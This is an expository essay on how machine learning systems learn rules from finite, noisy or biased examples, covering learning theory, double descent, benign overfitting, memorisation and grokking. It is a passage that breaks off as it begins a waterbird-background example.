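# Whether machine learning systems can follow intended rules despite overfitting and dataset bias

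## How a trained system gets a rule from examples

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than from instructions that a programmer has written out in full. A bank that wants software to sort loan applications could code its criteria directly, or it could collect thousands of past applications, each with the loan officer's decision, and run an algorithm that searches for a function that reproduces those decisions. Engineers use the second method when nobody can write the criteria down completely, as is usually the case with recognising faces, translating sentences or holding a conversation.

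The intended rule is the one that the designers or users want the system to apply in all cases, not only in the examples. The learned rule is the input-output function that the trained system computes, whether or not anyone can state it. The two may differ because the examples are finite, some have wrong answers, and the people who collect them get more of some kinds of case than of others. Some writers doubt that a system trained on such examples can follow a rule at all, or take part in the shared practices in which people train, correct and hold one another to standards. How much the defects in the examples matter depends on how training produces a rule from them.

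### Training and testing

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the designers want for it. For example, a completed loan form might be labelled "approve" or "reject". The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. A loss function measures the gap between the model's outputs and the labels as a single number, which is high when the outputs are badly wrong and near zero when they agree with the labels. For each parameter, the training algorithm works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples, then shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this step very many times. Language models learn mostly in the same way, but nobody has to write the labels, because the input is a stretch of text and the label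 is the word or piece of a word that came next.

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a system has learned the rule, since a system that had only memorised the examples would achieve it too. Engineers therefore hold out part of the data as a test set before training and measure the system's error on it. This estimates generalisation, which is how well the system performs on cases that were not in the training data.

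The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a precise version of this set-up in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates it with a child who looks at pictures while an adult tells her which ones show a dog. The pictures come from an unknown probability distribution, D. The target f is the correct classification, the hypothesis h is the learner's best guess at it, and the error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh picture from D. The training pictures also come from D, and engineers normally build test sets the same way. Cases drawn in the same way as the training data are called in-distribution, and cases drawn in a different way are called out-of-distribution. Measuring error only on D is a serious restriction. Servedio remarks that an animal that has learned which plants to eat in the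 savannah may find its learning useless in a rain forest.

### Matching a rule, knowing that it matches, and following it

When a system does well on its test set, people tend to confuse three questions: whether the learned rule matches the intended rule, whether anyone can know that it does, and whether the system is following the rule or only conforming to it.

The learned rule and the intended rule are both functions, and they match where they give the same output for the same input. Wherever the intended rule gives an answer, the system's rule either matches it or doesn't, even if nobody can check. The overall match can be partial. For example, the bank's system might agree with the intended rule on 97% of the forms that customers actually send in and on a much smaller share of unusual forms.

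A test set provides part of the evidence that a system has learned the intended rule. An error rate measured on 1,000 fresh in-distribution cases lies within about four percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence, but the test gives no such assurance for other kinds of cases. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) argues that success on any finite set of cases, even one that includes out-of-distribution cases, does not by itself establish that a model has acquired the rule for cases outside the set. The argument builds on the philosopher Saul Kripke's observation that a finite record of sums fits both addition and a deviant rule that differs from addition only on sums outside the record. This logic is hard to dispute, though it applies to a finite test of anyone or anything.

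Conforming to a rule means behaving as it requires, while following it also means being guided by it and answerable to it. For example, an observer sees a person walk silently through a cemetery and credits her with keeping a rule of reverence, but she may only have a sore throat and may never have heard of the rule. Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), who give this example in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, think it is still unclear how anyone could determine objectively whether a system follows a rule or merely fits a description of one.

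Accounts differ on what following a rule requires beyond behaviour that fits it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, argues that a machine can generate sequences that fit arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following it requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which studies artificial agents that developed a signalling system through trial and reward, holds that whether such agents follow their rule or only accord with it depends on one's philosophical commitments, and that the structural facts are the same either way.

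A system can follow a rule without matching it perfectly. A child who gets 7 × 8 wrong but accepts the correction is still following the rule for multiplication. A stopped clock that happens to show the right time is not following a rule. An error rate therefore does not settle whether a system follows a rule, and evidence about defective training data mainly concerns how closely the system's outputs match the rule.

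### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the loan form has ten yes/no questions. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to fill it in. A rule assigns either "approve" or "reject" to each of these, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

Suppose the bank now has correct labels for 900 different forms, which is nearly nine-tenths of all possible forms and far better coverage than any real dataset has. Those labels fix 900 rows of the table and leave 124 open, so 2^124 rules, about 2 × 10^37, agree with every example. On any open row, exactly half of these rules have "approve" and half have "reject", so the examples alone don't favor either answer.

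A finite set of examples is compatible with many rules that differ on further cases, which is called underdetermination. A number puzzle in Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates this. In the puzzle, 1 and 4 yield 5, 2 and 5 yield 12, and 3 and 6 yield 21. One method multiplies the first number by one more than the second. Another adds both numbers to the previous line's result. Both methods reproduce all three lines, but on the puzzle's last line the first gives 96 and the second gives 40. People in an office argued over which answer was right, and each side thought its own was obvious.

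A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one rule over others that also fit the examples. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined the term in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted by Gordon and Desjardins). *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts Mitchell's proof that an algorithm without any such bias cannot outperform memorisation. In the loan table, for example, a learner that gives equal weight to all 2^124 rules that fit the examples can only repeat its 900 stored answers and guess the rest at random.

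### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned this kind of counting into a result about learning algorithms, the no-free-lunch theorem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. A bowl of oatmeal has three yes/no features (temperature, colour, smell), so there are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to sort them into tasty and not tasty. After someone has tasted six kinds, four sortings remain possible. Whatever an algorithm predicts for the two untasted kinds, it is right about both in one of the four sortings, right about one in two of them, and wrong about both in the last. Its average score is therefore one half, and so is that of every other algorithm, including unreasonable ones.

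The general theorem has the same form. If all possible labellings are weighted equally, every learning algorithm has an expected accuracy of 50% on inputs it has not seen. Wolpert concluded that cross-validation, in which an engineer tests several algorithms on held-out portions of the data and keeps the best, has no better formal justification than anti-cross-validation, in which the engineer keeps the worst.

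That conclusion depends on treating all labellings as equally likely, which assumes that the six tasted bowls carry no information about the other two, and likewise for any number of bowls. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe this as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, in which case it is no surprise that all learners do equally badly. Wolpert's reply was that nobody can rule out such a world by pure reasoning, so the user of an algorithm must show that the actual world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the uniform weighting is itself an assumption that Wolpert never justified, which seems right. In any case, Wolpert wrote in the same work that he was not claiming that algorithms are equal in practice.

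A weaker but important claim still holds. Every algorithm that maps data alone to a conclusion performs badly in some situation where another algorithm performs well, so no universal learner exists. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't see this as a cause for scepticism, because many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. One can then prove that the algorithm does about as well as that set allows. The guarantee is relative to the user's choice of set, which is where the inductive bias enters.

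There is also evidence that the real world differs from the average over all possible worlds. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. A loan rule is a string of 1,024 bits, one per form. By a standard inequality they cite, at most one rule in 2^99 has a description even 100 bits shorter than the full table. The no-free-lunch average therefore consists almost entirely of rules that can't be stated much more briefly than by listing every case. In contrast, the researchers trained neural networks on a range of tabular and image datasets and used them to compress the labels to well below the size that random labels would need.

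An intended rule must have a pattern, unlike most possible rules, because people can state it, or at least apply it to case after case without a list. It is therefore no objection that researchers compile only datasets in which they expect a pattern.

### How many examples are enough

Given a set of candidate rules, it is possible to calculate how many examples suffice. Call the set H and let |H| be the number of rules in it. Suppose H contains the true rule, the labels are all correct, and the examples are independent draws from a distribution D. Servedio states the result, which goes back to Anselm Blumer and colleagues in 1987, for a learner that outputs any rule in H that fits all m examples. It is enough that

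m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, ε (epsilon) is the highest error rate the user will accept on fresh cases from D, and δ (delta) is the highest probability the user will accept that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee fail. If m is at least this large, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner outputs a rule with an error rate of at most ε.

In the proof, a rule is bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), where e is the base of natural logarithms. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one agrees with all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

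In the loan form example, suppose the bank knows that its rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "has a steady income and has no unpaid debts". Each of the ten questions can be a required yes, a required no, or left out, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible conjunctions. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 280 examples. If the forms arrive at random, 280 of them will include about 245 different ones, less than a quarter of the table, but the learner can fill in the rest with at most 5% error.

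A simple algorithm does this. It starts with all twenty conditions, a yes and a no for each question. For every approved application, it removes the conditions that the application fails to meet. "Has a steady income" is never removed, because every approved applicant has one. "Owns a car" is removed as soon as the algorithm reaches an approved applicant without a car. The conditions left at the end are the learned rule, which can err only by rejecting people it should have approved.

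If the bank doesn't know that the rule is a conjunction, H must contain all 2^1024 rules. The formula then gives 14,256 examples, about fourteen for every possible form. By then the bank has almost certainly seen every form, so there is nothing left to generalise to. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, not the smallest, but no better proof could yield predictions about unseen forms, because H contains every possible labelling of them. After the 280 examples that nearly settle the rule when it is known to be a conjunction, the unrestricted learner is still guessing on three-quarters of the forms.

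The finite number of examples is therefore an obstacle only when there are too many candidate rules. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of bits it takes to single out one rule, which is 16 for a conjunction and 1,024 for an arbitrary rule. The theorem's guarantee does not hold if labels are wrong, the distribution shifts after training, or the set H leaves out the intended rule.

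### Where neural networks get their inductive bias

Nobody hands a neural network a list of 59,049 conjunctions. A network of modest size can represent any of the 2^1024 loan rules, so counting its candidates gives a worthless guarantee, and for a time many researchers regarded the success of such networks as a mystery. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the mystery comes from counting the candidates when one should weigh them. Let each rule h have a weight P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to one. For n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

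true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The formula now uses the weight of the particular rule that training arrived at instead of the number of rules. A natural choice is to halve the weight for each additional bit in the rule's description. Suppose n = 900, δ = 0.05 and the learned rule makes no errors on the examples. If the rule has a 16-bit description, its true error is at most about 9%. If it needs all 1,024 bits, the formula allows an error of 63%, which is worse than tossing a coin and so guarantees nothing. A learner can therefore have every rule available to it and still generalise, provided that it finds a short rule when one fits.

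Wilson calls this graded preference among rules a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a restriction that excludes some rules entirely. The bounds can be informative for real networks. He cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showing, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Actual error rates on that collection are much lower, so the theory explains a good part of the generalisation but not all of it.

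Architecture, the wiring of the network, is the most visible source of the bias. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small detector at every position in the picture. It is in effect a fully connected network with most of the connections removed and the rest forced to share parameters, which builds in the assumption that a cat in the left corner is the same sort of thing as a cat in the right. Such an assumption can be wrong, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the advantage of one architecture over another as highly dependent on the data and the task. Network size also matters. According to Wilson, larger networks tend to end up, after training, with functions that compress into less memory than those of smaller networks, which surprises many people. He regards the reason as an open question.

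The training procedure influences which rule a system learns, through the loss function, penalties on large parameter values and perhaps the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Many researchers have credited the optimiser's random choice of examples at each step with steering networks towards rules that generalise. Wilson cites two experiments as evidence against this. Jonas Geiping and colleagues removed the randomness by training large networks on the whole dataset at every step, and lost little accuracy. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used no optimiser. They drew parameter settings at random until one fit the data, and the results were competitive with those of ordinary training. Wilson's explanation is that, among the settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up a far larger volume than those that do not. The experiments show that the optimiser's bias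 is not necessary, but not how much it contributes in ordinary use. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) lists optimisation algorithms among the sources of biases that engineers introduce unintentionally and may not understand well.

Then there is pretraining, a first round of training on a large general collection of data, after which engineers adapt the network to a particular task. What the network picked up in the first round acts as inductive bias in the second. Vision transformers, for instance, lack the convolutional network's hard-wired treatment of position, yet Wilson reports a finding that after training they can treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do. Some of the preference for simplicity seems to be there before any data arrive. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, on number sequences and found that it gave far higher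 probability to sequences that a short formula generates. Language models with random parameters, fresh from initialisation, showed the same tilt. (Wilson is one of the authors of that paper as well, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

The simplest rule that fits the examples may not be the intended one. If every creditworthy applicant in a bank's files happened to apply through the same branch, "applied through that branch" would be a simpler rule than the one the bank intended, and a system biased towards simplicity would favour it.

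### Four senses of "bias"

Machine learning requires inductive bias, but in ordinary speech a biased system is a defective one. These two meanings have caused much confusion. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) classifies the meanings of "bias" and notes that the established technical sense seems, on the surface, to have nothing in common with the one in news reports. Four senses matter for whether a system can follow intended rules.

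Statistical bias is systematic error, the part of an estimate's error that does not average out over many samples. It can result from the wrong inductive bias. For example, a straight line fitted to data that follow y = x² will be off however much data one collects (*The Technology of Outrage*). *How to Shift Bias* finds that, in a simple model of a learner guessing bits, statistical bias is lowest when the inductive bias is maximally strong and correct, and highest when it is maximally strong and incorrect.

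Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the training data and the cases or standards that the intended rule covers. For example, the bank might have files only from its city branches but want a rule for the whole country. Learners need inductive bias but not dataset bias. Terminology varies, and the philosophers David Danks and Alex London count unrepresentative data under statistical bias, according to the summary of their scheme in *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024).

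Moral bias is a departure from a moral standard such as equal treatment, and it can occur even when the data are a perfect sample. If loan officers unfairly turned down one group for twenty years, a system trained on a complete and accurate record of their decisions will learn the unfairness too.

In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) look for what such uses have in common. They find Danks and London's formula, "deviation from a standard", too broad, since it would make any crime a bias. They instead define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context, and they advise anyone who calls a system biased to specify which symmetry it breaks and whether breaking it is undesirable. This advice is useful for the bank's archive, where the presence of dataset bias depends on the intended rule. The archive has no dataset bias if the rule was "decide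 as our officers decided", and a system can learn that rule from it faultlessly. But the same files deviate systematically from "lend to whoever will repay", so if that was the intended rule, a system that reproduces them perfectly has learned the wrong one.

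## Overfitting and noisy labels

A system overfits when it fits accidental features of its training examples and therefore does worse on new cases. Suppose three applicants in the bank's archive had double-barrelled surnames and all three defaulted. A flexible learner can fit this coincidence by rejecting everyone with such a name. Label noise, meaning random errors in the answers attached to the examples, adds more accidental features to fit. If a clerk ticked "reject" on a form that the officer had approved, a learner can match that label only by departing from the officers' rule.

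### The classical account

When the answer is a number, the expected error splits exactly into three parts. Say the bank wants to predict what percentage of a loan a certain kind of customer will repay. Let f be the true average for such customers, and let s² be the variance of individual repayments around it. The prediction h depends on which customers happened to be in the training sample, so let h̄ be the average prediction over all the samples the bank might have drawn. Then

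expected squared error = (f − h̄)² + average of (h − h̄)² + s².

The term (f − h̄)² is the squared bias, in the statistical sense of systematic error. The average of (h − h̄)² is the variance, which measures how much the prediction varies between training samples. The last term, s², is irreducible noise, which remains even if the prediction always equals f. For example, if f is 80 and training produces a prediction of 70 on half of the possible samples and 78 on the other half, the average prediction is 74. The squared bias is then 36 and the variance is 16. If s² is 25, the expected squared error is 77.

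A more flexible model usually has less bias, because it can fit the true rule more closely, and more variance, because it also fits chance patterns in the sample. On the classical account, the error on new cases therefore falls and then rises as one adds parameters, and the engineer tries to find the number of parameters that minimizes it. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's corollary that a model with zero training error has overfitted and will typically do badly on new data.

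The bias-variance decomposition is an identity, so it holds for any learner, including a network with billions of parameters. The corollary also requires variance to keep rising as the number of parameters grows, which is often false for large networks. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error can fall while variance is still rising, so checking this requirement means measuring bias and variance separately.

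### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the label on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs with one of the ten classes chosen at random, so that a frog might be labeled "truck". They trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings they used for the true labels. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters got 100% of the random training labels right but scored 9.78% on the test set, about chance level. The same network scored 85.75% on the test set when trained on the true labels.

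The result also held on the much larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels, and the networks still fitted the labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment rules out the possibility that large networks generalise because training confines them to a set of simple rules. No simple rule fits the random training labels, so a learner confined to such a set would have made many errors on them. The networks made almost none. This fits Wilson's account of a soft preference for simple rules, which a network can depart from when the labels require it.

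Regularisation, the family of techniques that discourage complicated fits, does not explain the good results either. Turning all of it off on ImageNet lowered test accuracy substantially, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but that is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, an experiment more relevant to label noise. The networks fitted every training label at every level of corruption, and test error climbed steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing as more labels were randomised. The networks memorised the wrong labels but still learned from the correct ones. Even wholly random labels don't prevent a network from learning something about the inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first can help a network on a later task with real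 labels, although under some conditions it hurts.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues studied what happens to the U-shaped curve when parameters are added beyond the point where a model fits its training data perfectly. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. With 10,000 training images, the model could fit every label once it had 10,000 random features. Test error first followed the classical U, then rose sharply to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability. As more features were added, it fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They named this curve double descent. They found a similar curve for ordinary two-layer networks, which needed roughly 40,000 parameters to fit the labels of 4,000 digits from ten classes, and for random forests, which average the outputs of many decision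 trees.

Their explanation is that a model barely large enough to fit the data can do so in essentially one way, and its curve has to bend sharply to pass through every point. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find one with small coefficients, which makes the function smoother. In one illustration, they fitted ten data points with 40 features and then with 4,000. The overall size of the coefficients fell from about 695 to about 159, and the curve between the points became visibly smoother. This probably explains part of what happens in neural networks, but not all of it. Zhang and colleagues had already found a case on MNIST where a change in preprocessing halved the test error while the overall size of the coefficients grew from 220 to 390.

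In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same curve in modern architectures. They trained ResNet18 image networks, ranging from very narrow to standard width, for 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. Test error peaked at about the width where the networks became able to fit all the labels, including the wrong ones. Adding label noise made such peaks more prominent. With clean labels, the CIFAR-10 curve only flattened, but CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, produced a peak even without noise.

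Two of their other findings go against common advice. When a large enough network was trained on noisy labels, test error fell, rose and then fell again, so longer training corrected the overfitting that had developed earlier. And some sizes of translation model did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. Nakkiran and colleagues relate their findings to effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure can reach near-zero training error. Their informal hypothesis is that test performance can suffer when this number is close to the number of training examples, but they do not know how close it has to be.

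The practical importance of double descent is easy to overstate. The peak in test error mostly disappears if the engineer stops training at the best moment. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It also isn't specific to deep learning. Wilson notes that linear models show it too, and traces it to three decades before Belkin's work.

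### A case where every number can be worked out

Suppose a linear regression has n = 100 examples, each with p inputs drawn independently from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Each label is a weighted sum of all p inputs plus noise of variance s², and the learner has to recover the weights. The strength of the signal is r², the sum of the squared true weights. A rule that always predicts zero has an excess error of r², meaning error beyond the irreducible s².

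When p is smaller than n, ordinary least squares has no bias, so the excess error consists entirely of variance. A standard fact about Gaussian matrices gives its expected value as

s² × p/(n − p − 1).

When p is larger than n, infinitely many weightings fit all 100 labels exactly, noise included. The usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero. The expected error from noise is then s² × n/(p − n − 1), the earlier formula with n and p exchanged. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that the fit is now also biased, missing an expected share of 1 − n/p of the squared signal.

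| Inputs (p) | Share of squared signal missed | Excess error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.02s² |
| 90 | 0 | 10s² |
| 98 | 0 | 98s² |
| 500 | 80% | 0.25s² |

Up to p = 98, the results in the table match the classical account of overfitting, and the harm from noise becomes severe. At p = 500, the noise harms predictions less than it did at p = 50, even though the model now fits every noisy label exactly. This is because the model spreads the adjustments needed to fit the noise over 500 weights, and these tiny adjustments mostly cancel out on a new example.

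The bias is large, at 0.8r², because a hundred examples determine the weights along only 100 of the 500 directions, and the smallest-norm fit sets the weights to zero along the rest. Having many more directions than examples limits the harm from noise, but it also means the model learns little of the rule. Its total excess error is 0.8r² + 0.25s², which is lower than that of always predicting zero only if r² is more than about 1.25 times s². So a system that fits noisy labels with little harm has not necessarily learned the intended rule. Checking whether it has requires measuring the bias separately from the effect of the noise.

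The example also shows how more data can hurt, which *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines in detail. When p is 98, noise adds 1.06s² to the error at 50 examples and 98s² at 100. The extra examples remove the bias, which was 49% of r², but the total error still rises unless the signal is very strong.

Learners usually do better on real data than in this example. The example's 500 inputs all vary equally and independently, so they have no structure that the learner's preference for small weights could exploit. Hastie and colleagues also study a case in which the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities that determine the answer. In that case, each additional input gives more information about those quantities, and the error can keep falling as p grows.

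### Harmless, mild and ruinous overfitting

Researchers in this area use "overfitting" to mean fitting every training label, including noisy ones, whether or not accuracy on new cases suffers. This lets them call some overfitting "benign", which would be a contradiction under the ordinary definition. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) distinguishes three outcomes by what happens as the number of noisy training examples grows.

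- Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best that any rule could achieve.
- It is tempered if the error settles at a level above the best possible, and the gap depends on the amount of noise.
- It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit, or, in sorting tasks, ends up no better than guessing.

A learner that gives each new case the label of the most similar stored case is tempered. If 10% of the stored labels are wrong, then with plenty of data it copies a wrong label about 10% of the time, and more data of the same quality won't help. The regression example becomes catastrophic if the number of inputs is always two more than the number of examples. The error from noise is then n × s², which grows with every additional example.

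Benign overfitting requires more, and *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out the conditions for the smallest-norm fit. Roughly, the inputs must vary strongly in a few directions, few enough for the examples to determine the signal there, and weakly in very many others, where the noise can spread out harmlessly. One condition is that the total variance of the inputs, divided by the variance in the strongest direction, must be small compared with n. In the example with 500 equal inputs, this ratio is 500 and n is 100, so the condition fails. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the shape of the distribution can also matter. When the learner minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, the results can be quite different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

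*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* finds that overfitting is typically tempered in neural networks used in practice. This agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose test error rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. An engineer who trains a network to fit mislabelled data should therefore expect test error to rise roughly in proportion to the number of wrong labels.

### When memorising helps

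In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argues that a learner sometimes has to memorise individual labels to reach the best accuracy. He counts an example's label as memorised if the learner predicts it after training on the full dataset but would be unlikely to predict it after training without that example.

The argument depends on rare cases. Many natural datasets have a long tail of case types that each appear only once or twice. Suppose a fifth of the bank's applicants belong to 200 rare types (a lighthouse keeper, a retired jockey), each making up one applicant in a thousand, and that within each type the right answer is always the same. In a sample of 1,000 forms, about 74 of these types will appear exactly once. Together they account for about 7.4% of future applicants, and the bank has only one form to learn from for each type. If nothing else about these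 people predicts the answer, a learner that ignores one-off examples has to guess for these applicants and gets half of them wrong, which adds 3.7 percentage points to its error rate. Memorising the examples removes this loss if their labels are correct, and reduces it to about 0.7 points if 10% of the labels are wrong.

A learner can't distinguish a rare but genuine case from a labelling error. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that a model is likely to memorise both, and that only some of the memorised examples help it with any test case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can lower accuracy when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare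 cases can also help a model with new combinations of them.

A system can memorise examples and still have learned a rule. English forms most plurals with an -s, but fluent speakers have also memorised exceptions such as "oxen". If the intended rule has exceptions, a system that didn't memorise them would follow it less well.

### Grokking

Some networks memorise answers first and later replace them with a general method. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in *Grokking* (2022) while training small networks on tables of arithmetic-like operations. A network would fit its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on the rest of the table. After much more training, with nothing else changed, its accuracy on the unseen entries rose to 100%. This took longer when the network had fewer training examples.

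The case researchers understand best is modular addition, which works like a clock. With 113 numbers on the dial, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible sums, and the network is trained on only some of them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed the internals of a trained one-layer network to find out how it computed the rest.

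It turned out to be doing trigonometry. The network represents each number a as an angle on the dial, by means of cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. It combines the two numbers with the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. Each candidate answer c then gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum. At a single frequency w, some wrong answers come very close, with scores above 0.99. The network therefore adds up the scores for several frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

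Nanda and colleagues could then track this mechanism through training, which they divide into three phases. The network first memorises the training answers. The trigonometric mechanism then forms gradually, but accuracy on unseen sums remains poor because the memorised answers interfere. Accuracy jumps only in the last phase, when the network discards the memorised answers.

This is good evidence that training on a finite set of examples can produce a general procedure for the intended rule. It also bears on underdetermination, because a network that has memorised the training sums and one that calculates them give the same answers on those sums, but anyone who can read their mechanisms can tell them apart. Still, the network is tiny and the whole domain has fewer than 13,000 cases. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) remarks, the trigonometric (Fourier) method is specific to modular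 addition, and it would not carry over to ordinary sums of ever longer numbers.

The long delay does not seem essential. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to produce grokking in image and language tasks, where it does not normally occur, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, so it is not limited to neural networks.

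### How much language models memorise

A language model that completes a famous sentence may have stored it or may be predicting well, and the output alone doesn't show which. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate the two by measuring compression. They count a passage as memorised to the extent that it can be encoded in fewer bits using the model than using a reference model that captures only the general patterns of the data. They call this unintended memorisation, as opposed to generalisation.

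To find the maximum amount a model can store, the researchers trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter across models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. A model with 6.9 million parameters could hold the equivalent of about 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

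On ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less and performed better on new text. Double descent appeared at the same point. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to save capacity by using what the passages have in common. They also call this change grokking, but it depends on the amount of data, whereas Power and colleagues observed a change during training on a fixed dataset.

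Other measurements give different ceilings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter with an earlier estimate of about 2, which came from made-up facts instead of random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with its own family of models and got 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, it reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. The ceiling evidently depends on the architecture, the data and the length of training.

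The disagreement matters little for large models, because all of these figures imply a capacity far smaller than the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that. Compressing the text would not come close to closing the gap. This calculation extrapolates from models hundreds of times smaller, but a related prediction held up at a larger size. Morris and colleagues used the ratio of capacity to data to predict how well an outsider could tell whether a given passage had been in the training set. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the results were within about four percentage points of the predictions. By the same formula, current language models have so much training data that an outsider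 could only guess for an average passage.

These are averages over deduplicated data, so a large model may still store particular passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times. But a model of this kind cannot get a low loss across its whole training set by memorising. It has to rely on regularities, and a regularity that comes from how people collected the text lowers the loss just as well as one that belongs to the intended rule.

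## Dataset bias and the rules it teaches

A larger sample usually reduces the harm from accidental patterns, but not from bias in how people collected or labelled the examples, because new examples from the same source have the same bias. Dataset bias arises in three main ways. A cue that is not part of the intended rule may accompany the right answer, as when most photographs of ducks include water, and this can make a rival rule look better than the intended one. The sample may lack some kinds of case, as when a bank has files only from its city branches, which leaves open the choice between the intended rule and a rival. Or the labels may be systematically wrong, as when reviewers judged one group more harshly than another, so that some of the intended rule's correct answers count as errors.

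### When the background predicts better than the bird

Suppose an engineer trains a system to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using equal numbers of photographs of each. The intended rule is to judge by the bird. Some birds are blurred or half hidden, so even the best classifier that uses only the bird is right in 90% of photographs. The background matches the bird (water for waterbirds, land for landbirds) in 95%. Suppose also that errors from the two cues are independent within each class, so a duck on dry land is no harder to identify by its appearance than a duck on a lake.

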